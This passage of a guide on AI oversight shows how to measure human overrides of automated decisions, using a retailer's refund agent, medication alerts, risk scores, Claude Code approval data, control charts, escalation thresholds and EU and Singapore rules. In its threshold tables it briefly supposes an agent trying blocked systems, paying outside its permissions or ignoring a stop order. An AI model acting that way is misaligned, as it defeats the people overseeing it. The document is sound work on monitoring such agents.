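The retailer has to weight these counts because the sample includes half of the overrides but only a ninth of the approvals. Each audited override stands for two cases and each audited approval for nine, so the estimate is 82 × 2 + 4 × 9 = 200 system errors in 2,000 cases, or 10%. Without weighting, the rate would be 86 in 300, or 29%. The team caught 164 of the 200 errors, which gives d = 82%, and reversed 36 of 1,800 correct decisions, which gives f = 2%.

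Rechecking as few as 20 overrides would usually tell A from B, since about 16 of A's would be right, compared with about two of B's. Missed errors are harder to measure. Finding four errors in 200 approvals is consistent with a true rate from about 0.8% to 5%, so the team's detection rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 92%. Seeded errors narrow this range with fewer cases because each one tests detection. A would catch about 49 of 60 and B about six. The audit is still necessary because it measures wrong reversals and includes kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

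Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates the same difficulty with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Oversampling the rare cases helps, but the results need reweighting, as above.

The auditor should decide each case without seeing what the system or the first reviewer decided. Even then, agreement doesn't prove that either person is right. As Jarmak notes, two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time. Two refund reviewers who both learned last year's returns policy would also agree, and the retailer would record their shared mistakes as correct decisions. Successful appeals help catch these mistakes, at least when a refund was wrongly refused.

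### The cases no reviewer saw

The override rate covers only escalated cases, so it leaves out the about 36 errors a day among the 1,800 unescalated refunds. A team like Team A misses only about seven errors in the 200 cases it reviews.

Errors can also move from one group to the other. Suppose an update makes the AI model more confident, and ten of the 20 wrong decisions that used to reach a reviewer now have confidence scores too high to trigger a review. Reviewers see 190 cases with ten errors, and their override rate falls from 10% to about 6%. The errors that reach customers rise from about 43 a day to 51, though a manager who looks only at the override rate might think the system had improved.

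The retailer therefore has to include unescalated cases in the audit, although a small sample would take a long time to reveal a change of this size. At 20 cases a day, a month's sample of 400 would contain about ten errors instead of eight, which could easily be chance. The retailer would notice sooner if it reran a few hundred old cases with known errors through the updated system and counted how many the system still got wrong without escalating.

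### Medication alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides since at least 2000. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that the dose is too high, that the patient is allergic or that two drugs interact badly. The doctor overrides the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. The alerts mostly come from fixed rules, and the software checks the doctor rather than the doctor checking the software, but the same formula applies. Here e is the share of alerts that are irrelevant to the patient, d is the share of irrelevant alerts that doctors override, and f is the share of relevant alerts that they override.

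*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The override rate was not a reliable guide to how many overrides were appropriate. In an intensive-care study by Rehr and colleagues, included in the review, doctors overrode about 80% of allergy alerts and 87% of drug-interaction alerts. The experts judged 83% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but none of the interaction overrides. Five of the 23 studies examined whether inappropriate overrides led to harm from the drugs, and all five reported more harm.

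Most such studies examine only the overrides, so they can't show how doctors handled the alerts they accepted. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined both accepted and overridden alerts in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patient records behind 382 alerts at a large emergency department in Seoul.

| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor followed the alert | Panel couldn't judge the response |
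|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The override rate was 92.9%, which is less alarming given that 92.7% of the alerts were irrelevant. The doctors overrode about 96% of the irrelevant alerts, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant ones, or 54%. With so few relevant alerts, the true override rate for them could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The panel judged 92.4% of all responses appropriate, but that figure is so high only because most alerts were irrelevant. The panel members also often disagreed at first about whether the doctor had responded appropriately (kappa 0.28), and settled their differences by discussion.

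An earlier study by the same researchers, which relied on the logs, had found an override rate of only 61.9%. The patient records showed that many doctors deleted an order after an alert, which the log counted as following it, and then prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours. Doctors had overridden at least 155 of the 182 sampled alerts that the log listed as followed. Park and colleagues point out that the hospital had also changed its alert database and that they had picked types of alert that doctors often override. They also sampled the log's two categories in nearly equal numbers, so 92.9% isn't the rate for the whole department.

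The retailer could make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer refuses a refund, but the agent proposes it again and a second reviewer approves it. The log then contains one override and one approval, even though the customer got the money. The retailer should count the final outcome of each order.

Doctors' stated reasons don't show whether an override was right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, found that the most common reason doctors gave for overriding an alert was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. In the same study, experts judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate because the drug combinations put patients at risk of seizures, dangerously low blood pressure and other harm.

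### Breaking the results down

An average over all reviews can hide a trigger that finds nothing or a group of customers whom reviewers treat badly. The retailer can break the results down in at least six ways, each of which can mislead for a different reason.

| Breakdown | What it may reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A trigger whose cases reviewers hardly ever correct | It may guard against a rare but very large loss |
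| Type of case | A product or reason for return that the system handles badly | Reviewers may not know the rules for it either |
| Affected group | Customers for whom reviewers miss more errors or reverse more correct decisions | Groups may make different kinds of request |
| Reviewer | Someone who needs training, or whose method others could copy | Reviewers may receive different cases |
| Time of day | Tiredness late in a shift | Different customers may write in the evening |
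| Model version | New kinds of mistake after an update | The returns policy or the season may have changed too |

Affected groups can have equal override rates but different final error rates. If reviewers treated requests in English the way A does and requests in other languages the way B does, they would override 10% in both groups, but the final error rates would be 3.6% for English and 18% for other languages. The retailer has to compare d and f across groups, which means auditing enough cases from each.

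A difference in override rates between reviewers or departments may come from the cases they get. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* analysed 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. Internal-medicine doctors overrode 60.8% of their alerts and emergency doctors 64.0%, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the doctor's grade and how ill the patient was. The retailer can solve this more easily by assigning cases to reviewers at random within each queue, so that lasting differences in their override rates reflect the reviewers.

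Breaking override rates down by the wrong factor can also hide the one that explains them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process them. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% when the patient hadn't (calculated here from the published counts). Rheumatologists overrode 57% and emergency staff 4%, perhaps because rheumatologists see more patients who already take these drugs rather than because they are careless.

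The same study shows how override rates based on only a few alerts can mislead. Doctors overrode 37% of alerts for white patients and none for Black or Asian patients, but there were only two alerts for Black patients and seven for Asian patients. If the true override rate were 37% for everyone, there would still be a 40% chance that doctors would accept both alerts for Black patients.

Results for individual reviewers are often just as unreliable. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered three years of alerts about drugs that can be risky for people with weak kidneys. Of the 584 prescribers, 544 received 20 alerts or fewer in that time, which is far too few to judge any of them individually.

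A refund reviewer handles about 330 cases a week. If the true override rate is 10%, the weekly figure will usually fall between 7% and 13%, so a change from 8% to 12% may be due to chance. If the retailer also tracks 30 subgroups, one or two will fall outside their 95% range each week by chance. The retailer can combine several weeks, withhold rates for very small groups, and check any surprising difference on new cases before acting on it. But a small group with apparently bad results needs a larger audit sample, because ignoring it would leave the affected customers unprotected.

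### Child-welfare workers and a faulty risk score

In the medication studies, the advice was usually irrelevant. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a tool whose advice was usually reasonable but sometimes wrong because of a software fault. The data are from 2015 to 2017, long before today's AI models, but organisations rarely discover such a fault and then let researchers study it.

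In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a statistical model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. The county labelled investigations of the highest-risk cases as mandatory, though a worker could still decline one with a supervisor's approval. A fault fed incorrect data into the model, so some families got the wrong score. Researchers later recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with those the workers had seen.

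Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen showed as mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so they overrode less than 34% of the correct ones. Unlike B's, their overrides weren't random, but they still investigated more than half of the families with a wrong label.

The workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. These outcomes are stronger evidence for the workers' choices than the comparison of scores, because the recalculated score is itself only a prediction and a family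 with a lower one may still have needed a visit. Some scores also differed because information about a case changed later, not because of the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could correct the scores because they heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The study was observational, so it couldn't test these explanations. If the explanations are right, a refund reviewer who sees only the model's summary would do worse, and so might one who has never decided refunds without the system.

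The researchers also looked for differences by race and poverty. After the tool was introduced, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that should have been mandatory, the rate didn't appear to depend on how poor the family's neighbourhood was. The researchers mention other studies in which judges' overrides of risk scores widened racial gaps, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

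### Overrides in lending

*Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) quotes a requirement that banks identify overrides of their credit ratings and "separately track their performance". Other organisations could do the same. A bank can compare how well the model's ratings and the final ratings, after overrides, separated borrowers who defaulted from those who didn't. If the final ratings did worse, the overrides are doing harm. The comparison needs many overrides, because a single borrower who defaults after an officer improved their rating proves little.

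Tasche also recommends looking at the direction of overrides. If officers mostly move borrowers to worse grades, the bank should investigate whether the model underestimates the risk of default. The retailer could do the same. If 80% of overrides turn a payment into a refusal, the system may be too generous or the reviewers too suspicious, and the audit sample can show which. Tasche says the evidence on whether overrides improve ratings is mixed.

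Lenders also see the results of overrides that approve a loan, but not of those that refuse one. When an officer refuses a loan despite a good rating, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it may never find out if the officer is wrongly refusing people.

The direction of overrides matters for discrimination. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who sees a warning whenever the model is unsure. If the model leans towards approval but the lender refuses anyway, and such refusals fall more often on a protected group, the warning can leave people in that group worse off than the model alone would. In principle, the lender could instead approve applicants whom the model underrates because it has little data on people like them, but the paper finds only weak evidence that this happens and advises against expecting it. A lender should therefore count overrides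 in each direction for each group, rather than assume that human review makes the outcome fairer.

### Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

Companies that supply AI agents can measure overrides on a much larger scale. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", but they may approve so often because nearly all the commands are safe.

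The approval rate can't distinguish between the two. Suppose one prompt in 100 is for a dangerous command. If users went from catching 13.6% of dangerous commands, the rate for Anthropic's paid testers, to catching all of them, the approval rate would fall only from 97% to about 96%. Most of the 3% that users reject must then be something else, such as safe but unwanted commands.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out commands that users had approved in advance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If users remove the routine prompts first, the remaining ones should be more doubtful on average, which makes a 97% approval rate more worrying. But the remaining prompts may come mostly from cautious users who never changed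 their settings. The published figures don't separate these users from those who did.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, a far higher share than of its commands, but a plan covers the whole approach rather than the one small step that a command usually is. The rejections show that people are willing to disagree with the agent, but don't show that they would notice a dangerous step inside a plan.

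Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

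That is plausible, but several other things could produce the same figures:

- Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic mentions this itself.
- New users start with a setting that requires approval for every action, so part of the shift may be people discovering the settings.
- An agent that runs without approvals may work for longer at a time, which leaves more opportunity to interrupt each turn.
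- People who dislike the tool stop using it, so users with 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

Interruptions also have more than one explanation, and often they have nothing to do with catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

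Among Anthropic's own employees, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as progress too. Both readings may be correct, since more interruptions can mean closer attention and fewer can mean better work by the agent. But a rate that can be read as progress whether it rises or falls doesn't measure oversight. A better test would show new and experienced users a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and compare how many in each group stop it.

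The data come from one company and mostly concern software, which people can test before they release it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift away from step-by-step approval may be slower, or look different, where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. A wrong refund doesn't produce an error message, so the retailer shouldn't assume its reviewers would notice the mistake by watching.

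### Teaching the system from overrides

Each override records a real case, the system's answer and the answer a person preferred. Engineers would otherwise have to pay experts for such examples, so overrides are a natural source of improvements to the system. The safest way to use them is for a person to read them, find out why reviewers disagreed with the system and change a rule. If 40 reviewers' notes mention the old 60-day limit, for example, an engineer can update the policy file, test the change on past cases and undo it if it fails.

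Other records can help confirm that the overrides were right. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* checked whether patients had received the drug before the alert that their doctor overrode. A patient who has tolerated the drug probably isn't allergic to it, so the hospital can correct the record instead of repeating the alert. The retailer could similarly check whether the courier later found a parcel that the customer had reported missing.

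Retraining an AI model on overrides can teach it patterns that nobody could write as a rule, but it also teaches it the reviewers' mistakes. Reviewer A's overrides are right 82% of the time, while reviewer B's are wrong 90% of the time. If the retailer pooled equal numbers from both, more than half of the overrides would teach the model to make errors. The reason codes don't prevent this, because B may believe that each override corrected an AI error.

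Approvals have a similar problem. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who accepts 95% of an AI system's recommendations without much thought. A naive training method would count each acceptance as an expert's agreement, though it carries almost no information.

Singh and colleagues also describe how a lack of skill can look like a preference. Suppose a system correctly recommends a heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 primary-care doctors override it because they don't feel confident prescribing it. A model trained on their choices would learn to stop recommending the drug, when it should keep recommending it and the doctors should get support. They call this *suppression bias*. At the retailer, reviewers who don't understand customs forms might refuse refunds on returns from abroad, and the system would learn to refuse them too.

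Their proposed remedy is to estimate each clinician's skill along with the value of each action. The chance that a clinician prefers an alternative a to the recommendation r is

P(a preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a) − R(r)]),

where R is the value of an action and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The factor β rises with the clinician's skill at that kind of decision. If the alternative is better by two units, a clinician with β = 1 prefers it 88% of the time, while one with β = 0.1 does so only 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The model should therefore learn less from the second clinician's choices.

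Treating unskilled reviewers as noisy isn't enough when they all err in the same direction, as the 35 doctors do, so Singh and colleagues also sort overrides into five types: private information about the patient, real disagreement, practical constraints such as lack of time, a local protocol, and lack of skill. Only real disagreement should directly change the model's estimate of which action is best. But clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the system would have to infer the type from patterns, and a wrong inference could reintroduce a bias. The researchers developed the framework while working with a healthcare provider and haven't yet published tests of its predictions.

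The model can learn prejudice in the same way. If reviewers are quicker to refuse customers who write in poor English, the model can learn to do so without anyone mentioning language. It would then apply the habit to all 2,000 requests a day, including the 1,800 that no reviewer sees. A project can easily overlook this risk. *Managers versus Machines* (2022), for example, models how loan officers adjust a scorecard's ratings but deliberately ignores whether the loans default. A model that predicted the officers perfectly would reproduce their errors as well as their good judgement.

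Retraining also makes the override rate a less reliable measure. Singh and colleagues hope that overrides will decline as the system learns the clinicians' judgement, but they will also decline if it learns the clinicians' mistakes. If the refund system learned to copy B perfectly, the override rate would fall to zero while the share of wrong decisions rose from 10% to 18%.

An organisation can also use overrides to look for problems without training a model on them. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording overrides in a standard form, with scores for how well each AI output fits the organisation's policy and the evidence. Managers could then see which tasks and models go wrong most often. A language model would assign the scores, and Tempest-Walters acknowledges that it may share the blind spots of the model it evaluates. The paper sets out a plan for testing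 the idea but leaves most of the testing to later work.

If the retailer does retrain the model, a second reviewer should first decide the overridden cases without seeing the earlier answers, and any correction this reviewer doesn't confirm should be left out of the training data. At $4 each, checking a week's 100 overrides costs $400. The training data should also include confirmed approvals and audited unescalated cases, because a model trained only on overrides would learn from an unusual tenth of the escalated cases. The retailer should keep some audited cases out of training and compare the old and new versions on them, separately for each group of customers. Retraining, like any other model change, also requires repeating the pilot.

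## Setting the levels at which management must act

Someone can find a pattern in the overrides without anyone being obliged to act on it. For example, the quality manager may see the override rate halve in March, raise it at a meeting, and hear that the new returns form probably explains it. An *action threshold* is a measured level or an event at which a named person or body must change, pause or stop the system. The retailer should set these thresholds before launch, before there are any bad results that people might try to explain away.

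Speed is another reason to decide in advance. In The Business Times, the software company's technology chief recalls asking a bank executive whether the bank could adjust what an agent was allowed to do as soon as circumstances changed. The executive called it a difficult question that needed more analysis. If managers begin that analysis after something has gone wrong, the system will keep deciding 250 requests an hour while they work on it.

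JPMorganChase lists practices for governing AI agents in its comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. They include escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions, human override, clear human accountability and circuit breakers, which cut a system off when it crosses a set limit. The retailer could adopt the same practices, but it would still have to choose the numerical limits.

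### Rates and single events

On an ordinary day, the refund system makes about 56 wrong decisions, so one more wrong refund gives management almost no information. But a working gate never lets a payment bypass it, so a single payment that does proves the gate is faulty. More money may go out the same way before anyone has enough cases to calculate a rate.

The retailer therefore needs two kinds of threshold. A rate, such as the override rate, needs a measurement period and a level that ordinary variation rarely reaches. An event such as a serious injury, an action outside the system's permissions or a failed stop needs only a clear definition and a deadline for responding.

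Blocked attempts should be tracked as a rate. If an agent tries to open the payroll system and is blocked, the control has worked. Shutting down the agent after every blocked attempt would halt refunds so often that staff would look for reasons not to report the attempts. A sudden rise in attempts still deserves an investigation, and any successful attempt should count as an event.

### A control chart for the override rate

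Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to help factories tell ordinary variation from a real change. The chart shows a rate over time, with a line at its usual level and a limit on each side. The limits are usually three standard deviations away. For a usual override rate p and n reviews, they are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 10% and 200 reviews a day, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The limits are about 3.6% and 16.4%, so the quality manager must act if there are seven or fewer overrides in a day, or 33 or more. A day with 28 overrides (14%) needs no explanation. The override rate varies less over a week's 1,000 reviews, so the weekly limits are narrower, at 7.2% and 12.8%.

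If nothing has changed, the daily rate will cross a limit on about one day in 300, and the weekly rate about once in seven years.

If the override rate drops from 10% to 6% because reviewers have become less attentive, eight more wrong decisions go out each day, at a cost of $640. Managers tend to worry about a rise in the rate and welcome a fall. Reviews may also get faster and queues shorter, so the team appears to be doing better. The daily chart would signal a drop of this size on only 8% of days, but the weekly chart would do so in 93% of weeks.

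If the override rate falls, the quality manager should recheck approvals, because that is where missed errors are. In 100 approvals, a senior reviewer would find about six errors if reviewers had become less attentive, but only about one if the system had improved. If the rate rises, overrides are more informative. After a rise to 14%, about 44 of 50 overrides should be correct if the system is making more errors, but only about 29 if reviewers are reversing more correct decisions.

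### False alarms and slow drift

A retailer with 30 daily charts, one for each trigger, product type and reviewer, would get a false alarm on about one day in ten, even with limits this wide. After a few months of false alarms, managers may stop investigating. It is better to require action on alarms from only a handful of charts and use the others only to look for ideas.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but several claims about the same faulty kettle are related. If the daily override rate actually had a standard deviation of three percentage points, a false alarm would occur about once in 30 days instead of once in 300. The retailer should compare the calculated limits with the variation in its own records, and widen them if that variation is larger.

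Control charts have a further weakness, which is that they treat each day or week separately. If the override rate slips from 10% to 8% and stays there, the daily chart would take 126 working days on average to signal it, or about six months. A *cumulative-sum chart*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, finds such a change sooner by adding up small differences. To look for a fall, the retailer can calculate

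Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (20 − xₜ) − 2),

where xₜ is the number of overrides on day t, 20 is the usual number and S starts at zero. Subtracting 2, which is half the change the retailer wants to find, stops ordinary variation from building up. The quality manager must act when S reaches 21, about five standard deviations of the daily count.

For example, suppose there are 16, 14, 17, 15, 16, 13, 18, 15 and 16 overrides over nine days. No day is unusual on its own, but the successive values of S are 2, 6, 7, 10, 12, 17, 17, 20 and 22, and the last crosses the level. A second total that uses (xₜ − 20) detects rises in the same way.

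| New override rate | Daily chart | Weekly chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12 working days | 5 | 4 |
| 8% | 126 working days | 31 | 11 |
| 12% | 27 working days | 25 | 11 |
| 14% | 6 working days | 6 | 4 |

The figures are average times to an alarm, and the cumulative-sum chart gives false alarms about as rarely as the daily chart. But it also accumulates the effect of deliberate changes. If the retailer widens a trigger to include easier cases, the override rate falls and S climbs even though nothing is wrong. The retailer therefore needs a new baseline after every change to the triggers, the returns policy or the model.

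### Levels for the other rates

If the retailer plants six errors a day, reviewers see 120 in 20 working days. It would be sensible to require management to act when reviewers catch fewer than 84 of them, since 84 is 70% of 120 and the pilot's minimum detection rate was 70%. A team that catches 82% in the long run would fall below 84 in less than one 20-day period in 1,000, while a team that catches 60% would do so 98% of the time. Four weeks is a long time to wait if reviewers' attention suddenly collapses, so the retailer could also require action when they catch fewer than 18 of the 30 errors planted in a week. The team that catches 82% would fall below 18 in about one week in 900.

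The age of the oldest case in the queue can give a warning within minutes. If the retailer has 30 minutes to cancel a card refund, a level of 20 minutes leaves ten minutes to act. But the level has to suit the staffing. About two cases a week would wait that long with four reviewers, but with three it would be about 26 a day, and the duty manager would be dealing with alarms all day.

The retailer audits 20 unescalated requests a day, or 400 in 20 working days, and expects eight errors at a 2% error rate. It can investigate at 13 errors and tighten the triggers at 17. Seventeen is just over three standard deviations above the expected eight, so waiting for it before doing anything would mean treating the system as safe until the evidence against it was strong. The pilot instead required evidence that the error rate was below 5%, and with 13 errors in 400 the audit would no longer meet that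 standard at 95% confidence. If the true rate is still 2%, about 6% of these periods will reach 13 errors, which is acceptable when the response is only an investigation.

Complaints are harder to turn into a rate, because nobody knows how many customers had reason to complain. The retailer can instead count the refusals that reviewers reverse each week at customers' request. For a count of rare events with a usual level c, the limits are c ± 3√c, so if the usual level is nine a week, the limits are 0 and 18. Since the count can't go below 0, the chart can never signal a fall, even if requests drop because a new page design has hidden the button for requesting a person. The chart is also slow to show a change, because customers have 14 days to ask.

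### A ladder of responses

Each threshold should lead to one of four responses: investigation, tighter triggers, a partial pause or a shutdown. An investigation takes a few hours of a senior reviewer's time, so the threshold for starting one can be sensitive. Tighter triggers send more cases to reviewers and work only if the team has time to review them.

They are also the wrong response when reviewers are missing errors. If a tired team catches half of the errors sent to it, a longer queue will probably lower that share. The team needs a lighter load, and the retailer should hold any payment it couldn't recover once sent until a second person has checked it.

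In a partial pause, the system still proposes decisions on one type of refund, but none takes effect until a person approves it. The level that triggers the pause can come from the cost rule for single cases, which gave a threshold of 8.3%. If the average error rate for a type of refund is higher than that, a person should check every case of that type.

For example, the system is wrong 20% of the time on goods from outside sellers, which account for about 90 unescalated requests a day. Reviewing them all would cost $360 a day and leave the retailer about $700 a day better off. It would also raise the mean wait with four reviewers from 1.3 minutes to about 13, so the manager who orders the pause needs authority to call in more staff.

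A full shutdown sends 2,000 requests a day to four reviewers, who can handle 320. It suits problems that managers can't confine to one type of refund, or whose cause they don't yet know.

The levels below follow from the retailer's own figures. Each deadline is the time by which the owner must have completed the action.

| Measure | Window | Level | Owner | Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
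| Override rate | One week, 1,000 reviews | Below 7.2% or above 12.8% | Quality manager | Two working days | Investigate: recheck 100 approvals after a fall, or 50 overrides after a rise |
| Override rate, cumulative sum | Updated daily | 21 in either direction | Quality manager | Two working days | Investigate in the same way |
| Refusals reversed at the customer's request | One week | 19 or more | Head of customer service | Two working days | Investigate: read all of them and look for a shared cause |
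| Errors among audited unescalated requests | 20 working days, 400 requests | 13 or more | Head of data | Two working days | Investigate and double the audit sample |
| Errors among audited unescalated requests | 20 working days, 400 requests | 17 or more | Head of data | One working day | Tighten the confidence trigger and add reviewers |
| Oldest case in the queue | Continuous | 20 minutes | Duty manager | Ten minutes | Add a reviewer, or release small refunds if the queue rules allow it |
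| Seeded errors caught | 20 working days, 120 errors | Fewer than 84 | Head of customer service | Same day | Lighten reviewers' load and hold payments above $300 for a second approver |
| Error rate for one type of refund | At least 100 audited requests | Above 8.3% | Payments manager | Same day | Partial pause for that type |

Single events need no window, because one is enough.

| Event | Owner | Deadline | Required action |
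|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may have suffered serious harm | Company lawyer | One hour | Pause the decisions involved, preserve the records and decide whom to notify |
| The system pays money or opens data outside its permissions | Head of data | 15 minutes | Shut down the agent, withdraw its access and look for earlier cases |
| Payments continue more than five minutes after a stop order | Most senior person on shift | At once | Shut down all payments through the bank or payment provider |

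If a stop fails, the order has to go to the bank or payment provider because the retailer's own stop mechanism is no longer reliable.

Every owner also needs a deputy, and the retailer should decide what happens if neither acts in time. The safest rule is that the next response on the ladder takes effect automatically. An owner may be tempted to raise a level to end an alarm, so someone else should approve any change, and nobody should change a level while an alarm is open.

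The owner must also have the power to take the required action. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the refund agent exchanges messages with a courier company's agent, the retailer can't pause the courier's agent. It can only close the connection and phone the courier, so the procedure should include the courier's number.

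### Suspension and reporting under the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act adds external deadlines to internal ones. In the wording adopted in 2024, Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The duty to suspend applies even if nobody has been harmed, so a deployer that waits for an injury may suspend use too late.

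After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. According to the amended text that Osborne Clarke compiled, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
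- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An organisation that watches only for accidents and outages would miss the third outcome. For example, a system that screens job applicants could cause a serious incident by discriminating unlawfully, even if nobody is injured and the software never fails.

Article 73 generally makes the provider responsible for reporting to the authorities. The provider must report immediately after establishing a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and in any case within a fixed period.

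| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The 15-day period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A hospital that takes ten days to tell its supplier could therefore leave the supplier only five days to report. If the hospital can't reach the supplier, the hospital must report the incident itself.

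Providers may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. They must also investigate, but they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. It is therefore safer to stop the system, preserve a copy, report the incident and then repair the system, although engineers tend to want to fix a fault at once.

The 2026 amendments changed other parts of the Act, so a firm should check these deadlines against the current text. Neither article binds the retailer, whose refund system isn't high-risk, but the EU's data-protection regulation applies to the retailer's customer data. If an agent exposes that data, the retailer must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

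### What Singapore expects of financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that boards and senior managers must regularly review AI policies and risks, and set up clear internal processes for reporting incidents. They can use an existing committee if it provides adequate oversight.

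MAS also expects them to set a clear *risk appetite*, the amount of risk the institution is willing to accept, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Action thresholds turn that appetite into numbers. For example, a bank whose board will accept "few" wrongful loan refusals could set a limit of 2% in a monthly audit, so that it can tell when there have been too many. The draft of November 2025 linked the two more directly. *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the compliance consultancy Waystone, lists AI risk appetite and thresholds among the things firms should add to their existing frameworks, along with escalation and incident reporting.

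For AI from outside suppliers, the guidelines describe something close to the upper part of the ladder. An institution that can't bring the risks within its appetite should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. The guidelines leave that decision to the institution and let it work out how best to meet their expectations given the nature and scale of its AI use. A bank and an insurer could therefore both follow the guidelines and stop the same supplier's system at very different error rates.

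The expectations apply in two phases. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, gives 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk-management systems. It gives 7 October 2028 for staff and technical capability and for controls over the AI life cycle, which include monitoring and human oversight. A board could therefore have to state its risk appetite a year before MAS expects the monitoring that would show whether the bank is within it. A bank that wants realistic thresholds should start collecting baseline data before the 2028 date.

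MAS also worked with banks and financial technology companies on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for AI agents that they published in July 2026. SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and the action that follows. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its four parts. The first confirms that the agent is on the institution's register. The second stores the institution's rules, and the third checks the proposed action against them. The fourth records every decision in a log that reveals tampering.

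The check has four possible outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. Under "observe", the action goes ahead but the institution flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. SAFR isn't binding. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate future rules. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents.

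SAFR's checkpoint checks one action at a time, so a bank still needs thresholds for the overall pattern. Counts of the four outcomes would be convenient data for these. If a payments agent normally has three in 1,000 actions denied and the figure rises to 12, the bank should find out why the agent is proposing forbidden actions four times as often, even if the checkpoint handled every action correctly.

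### Two cases at OpenAI in 2026

In a July 2026 post, OpenAI described pausing its staff's use of a model designed to work on long tasks, then restoring limited access with added monitoring. Thresholds can therefore matter before a product has customers. The limited access is also a practical example of a step between normal operation and shutdown.

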